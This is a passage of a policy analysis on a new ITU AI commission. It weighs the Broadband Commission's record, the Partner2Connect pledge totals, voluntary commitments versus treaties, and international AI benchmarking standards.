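The case against it has the same problem. Stokel-Walker argues that the Broadband Commission shows the limits of voluntary initiatives, because a quarter of the world is still offline after 15 years of advocacy. But the share might have been higher without that advocacy. The gap shows that advocacy was not enough, but not that it had no effect.

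Bogdan-Martin said at the Broadband Commission's fifteenth anniversary in 2025 that it had "put broadband at the front and centre of every global development conversation", the Broadband Commission reported. She also called its work transformative for expanding connectivity. The first claim is easier to believe than the second, because the Broadband Commission's closing message mostly counted publications, working groups and recommendations, which show how active it was but not whether it expanded connectivity. The message also named projects that continue its work, including Giga, a UNICEF and ITU scheme to connect schools. Munga credits the Broadband Commission with seeding Giga, which is probably the most tangible result anyone has claimed for it.

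The price target may be another. The Broadband Commission's targets expired at the end of 2025, but the ITU still measured countries against the 2 per cent limit in November 2026 and called it widely recognised. This year, landlocked developing countries and small island states, taken as groups, met the limit for mobile broadband for the first time. A shared target helps a minister show an operator that its prices are too high, but it can't force the operator to lower them.

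The 2 billion people still offline will probably be harder to help through advocacy. About 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so most people who are offline have a signal nearby. They may lack the money, a suitable phone or the skills to get online. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile package costs 6.1 per cent of average income, three times the target. Companies have much less reason to serve people who can't pay than to build networks where people can.

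### Money pledged and money spent

The ITU set up its pledge coalition, Partner2Connect, in 2021 with a target of 100 billion dollars by the end of 2026 (The Star, *UN says pledges for global connectivity project pass US$100bil*, 2026). On 8 July, the day the commissioners first met, ITU (2026) announced that pledges had reached about 121 billion dollars. More than 500 organisations had made 1,089 pledges.

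Two pledges seem to account for almost all of the latest increase. The ITU put the total at just over 82 billion dollars in March. During Geneva Digital Week, the Asian Development Bank announced a plan worth 20 billion and Microsoft announced one worth about 18 billion. If the ITU counted both in full, they make up about 38 of the 39 billion dollars added since March, and the total without them would still be well short of 100 billion.

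The headline is slightly misleading about both pledges. The bank aims to "mobilize" 20 billion dollars from public and private investors by 2035, so much of the money would have to come from others. Microsoft's 18 billion will pay for AI and cloud infrastructure, cyber security and training through 2029 in Australia, where very few of the world's offline people live. Microsoft also promised to connect more than 450 community hubs in Kenya by satellite, which is much closer to the coalition's purpose. The ITU gave no separate value for that promise.

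Pledged money can take years to produce a working connection, and some may never produce one. An operator that promises a rural network still has to approve the spending, get permits, build the masts and offer a price that villagers can afford. The total includes the promise at full value from the start. It may also include investments that companies would have made anyway, and the same dollar could appear twice if a bank counts private money it hopes to attract and the investor pledges it too.

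The ITU leaves delivery to the organisations that make the pledges, and they report on their own progress. In late 2022, shortly after this reporting began, organisations had reported on 202 of 552 pledges, according to ITU (2022). They described about 75 per cent of those as in progress and 10 per cent as complete, Telecom Review Asia reported. By the end of 2023 they had reported on 280 pledges, with almost three-quarters in progress, according to IT-Online. The "in progress" label doesn't show how much of the money an organisation has spent.

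The ITU says projects are under way in more than 190 countries, so the pledges have led to real work. But its July announcement gives no total for money spent. The progress figures on ITU's *Pledge Portal* cover pledges received up to a year earlier, so July's promises should not appear there until the summer of 2027. The full 121 billion dollars pledged would be less than 5 per cent of the 2.6 to 2.8 trillion that the ITU thinks universal, good-quality access by 2030 could require. Operators and governments also invest outside the scheme, so the shortfall is smaller than the difference between those figures.

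The AI commission may well collect pledges as Partner2Connect does. It wants joint commitments, and four companies that help lead Partner2Connect (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and ZTE) have people on the commission. It could improve on the model by publishing how much of each pledge is new money, who should benefit and by when, and by having an outsider check what has been spent.

### Divided rules and a crowded field

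Before the first meeting, Axios doubted that the commissioners could agree on concrete goals that would survive politics and calls for digital sovereignty (national control over data and technology). It expected "responsible AI solutions" to sound good in Geneva but be harder to apply across companies and countries with diverging rules.

A shared promise about medical chatbots, for example, might have to cover countries with different rules on patients' data. One may require the data to stay within its borders, another may allow companies to send it abroad, and a third may have no law on the subject. Commissioners from all three could endorse "responsible use of health data", but a developer couldn't use that phrase to decide where to put its servers. A more precise promise would require at least one government to change its rules.

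Axios thought the commission was most likely to succeed in bringing AI to people without internet access. This goal is easier to agree on, but the Broadband Commission had the same advantage and still missed most of its targets. To expand access, the new commission will need money and follow-up as much as agreement.

Munga draws a similar lesson from the Broadband Commission, writing that "elevating an issue is not the same as closing a gap". She still thinks the new commission could help Africa if it starts from plans African governments have already made. The African Union's AI strategy prioritizes agriculture, health, education and climate change. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence sets out what countries need to build for themselves, such as skills, data and computing power.

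Africa has more basic needs than AI. Only 53 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, according to World Bank figures that Munga cites. The African Development Bank estimates that the continent's infrastructure is underfunded by 68 to 100 billion dollars a year, so the planned 60-billion-dollar Africa AI Fund would not cover one year's shortfall. Munga wants the commission's companies to help raise private equity and blended finance, in which public funders take on some of the risk to attract private investors. That would suit a body with so many executives, but blended finance also needs public money, and the large donor governments have no seat on the commission.

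She is also right that many bodies already work on the commission's issues. The Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and the WSIS Forum cover access and trust, and the ITU already has Partner2Connect to collect pledges and the AI Skills Coalition to organise training.

Overlap between bodies burdens small governments the most. Microsoft can send different specialists to every meeting, while a ministry with three or four people working on AI has to choose which ones to attend. Overlap also lets each body leave a difficult subject to another more easily. The commission would be most useful if it asked its company members for things that only a chief executive can approve, such as cheaper computing power for African universities, and then asked about progress at the next meeting.

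### If a treaty is out of reach

Tomas Lamanauskas thinks binding global rules are out of reach for now. If he is right, critics who want such rules are comparing the commission with something that governments won't create soon. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, was only slightly less pessimistic. She called reaching a treaty before the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, "difficult", according to Stokel-Walker.

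They are probably right about a treaty. A voluntary body may then be better than none, particularly for access. But the lack of a treaty does not make voluntary promises more reliable. A company will usually keep a promise to train teachers, because it costs little and may win customers, but a promise to delay a profitable product over safety concerns is much harder to keep when competitors go ahead.

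Besides voluntary commitments, there are national rules, which can reach far beyond a country's borders, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. Rwanda or Namibia could not have forced that withdrawal, however. For smaller countries, company policies may matter more, and the commission could be useful here because its ministers could ask the companies to give users in Togo the same safety features and complaint procedures as users in France. The companies could refuse, but they would have to do so in front of governments whose business they want.

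### The standards route

Elsewhere at the summit, engineers and officials were working on technical standards. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, called these the most practical starting point for international cooperation on AI. Standards also begin as voluntary documents, but they specify exactly what to do, which a call to action rarely does.

The ITU adopted one of them, Recommendation F.748.44, in March 2025. The ITU calls its technical standards "Recommendations", and this one covers how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build chatbots and other products. Benchmarking means giving different models the same tests and comparing their scores. Supporters call F.748.44 the first international standard of its kind. They are now turning it into a working test system, and at the summit they launched an international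 initiative to develop it further.

The ITU also announced two new focus groups, one on embodied AI, such as robots, and the other on AI agents. The agents group's remit is wider than the identity problem Bogdan-Martin raised in her keynote, since the ITU also wants agents to remain trustworthy and accountable from development to retirement. Its backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French technology company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea. A focus group only does the groundwork for a standard, which other ITU members must then draft and approve, so an agreed system of agent identity could be years away.

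No company has to follow an ITU Recommendation unless a government makes it law. But customers can make a standard hard to avoid. Suppose a health ministry buying a medical chatbot requires every bidder to submit F.748.44 test results. A developer that has not run the tests cannot bid. If other ministries and a development bank copy the requirement, most developers will run the tests on all their models, including those they sell in countries that don't require them.

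Regulators and lenders can add to the pressure. A regulator may accept a recognised test as proof that a product meets a legal requirement, which makes any other proof slower and more expensive. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should base product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Philippe Metzger of the IEC told Stokel-Walker that linked standards make a company "more bankable", presumably because lenders see less risk in a product that many countries will accept.

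This route has its own weaknesses. A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail with real patients, particularly if the benchmark leaves out their language. AI also changes faster than standards bodies usually work. Kaspersen warned that AI's infrastructure is moving "at the pace of capital rather than the pace of institutions", and she thought the components needed to connect different countries' systems did not yet work together.

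China has taken standards more seriously than most countries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the work on testing models, and Chinese experts lead the embodied AI group, which will next meet in Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, an American chip and software company, chairs the ITU's study group on security. He complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, and said of his Chinese colleagues, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves".

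Chinese leadership does not make the tests biased, but Western companies that don't take part can't expect the tests to suit them. They may ignore these tests and use others. If buyers then split between rival standards, a developer could choose the easier one, and neither would constrain developers much.

The commission could help here without any new powers. Its eight governments and many of its companies buy AI, and they could promise to ask suppliers for results from the same set of tests. Anyone could read the governments' published tenders to check whether they kept that promise. Choosing the tests would be the hard part, because American executives might object to a system led by a Chinese state-backed academy. Singapore's work with ISO and the IEC on testing generative AI might be easier for both sides to accept.
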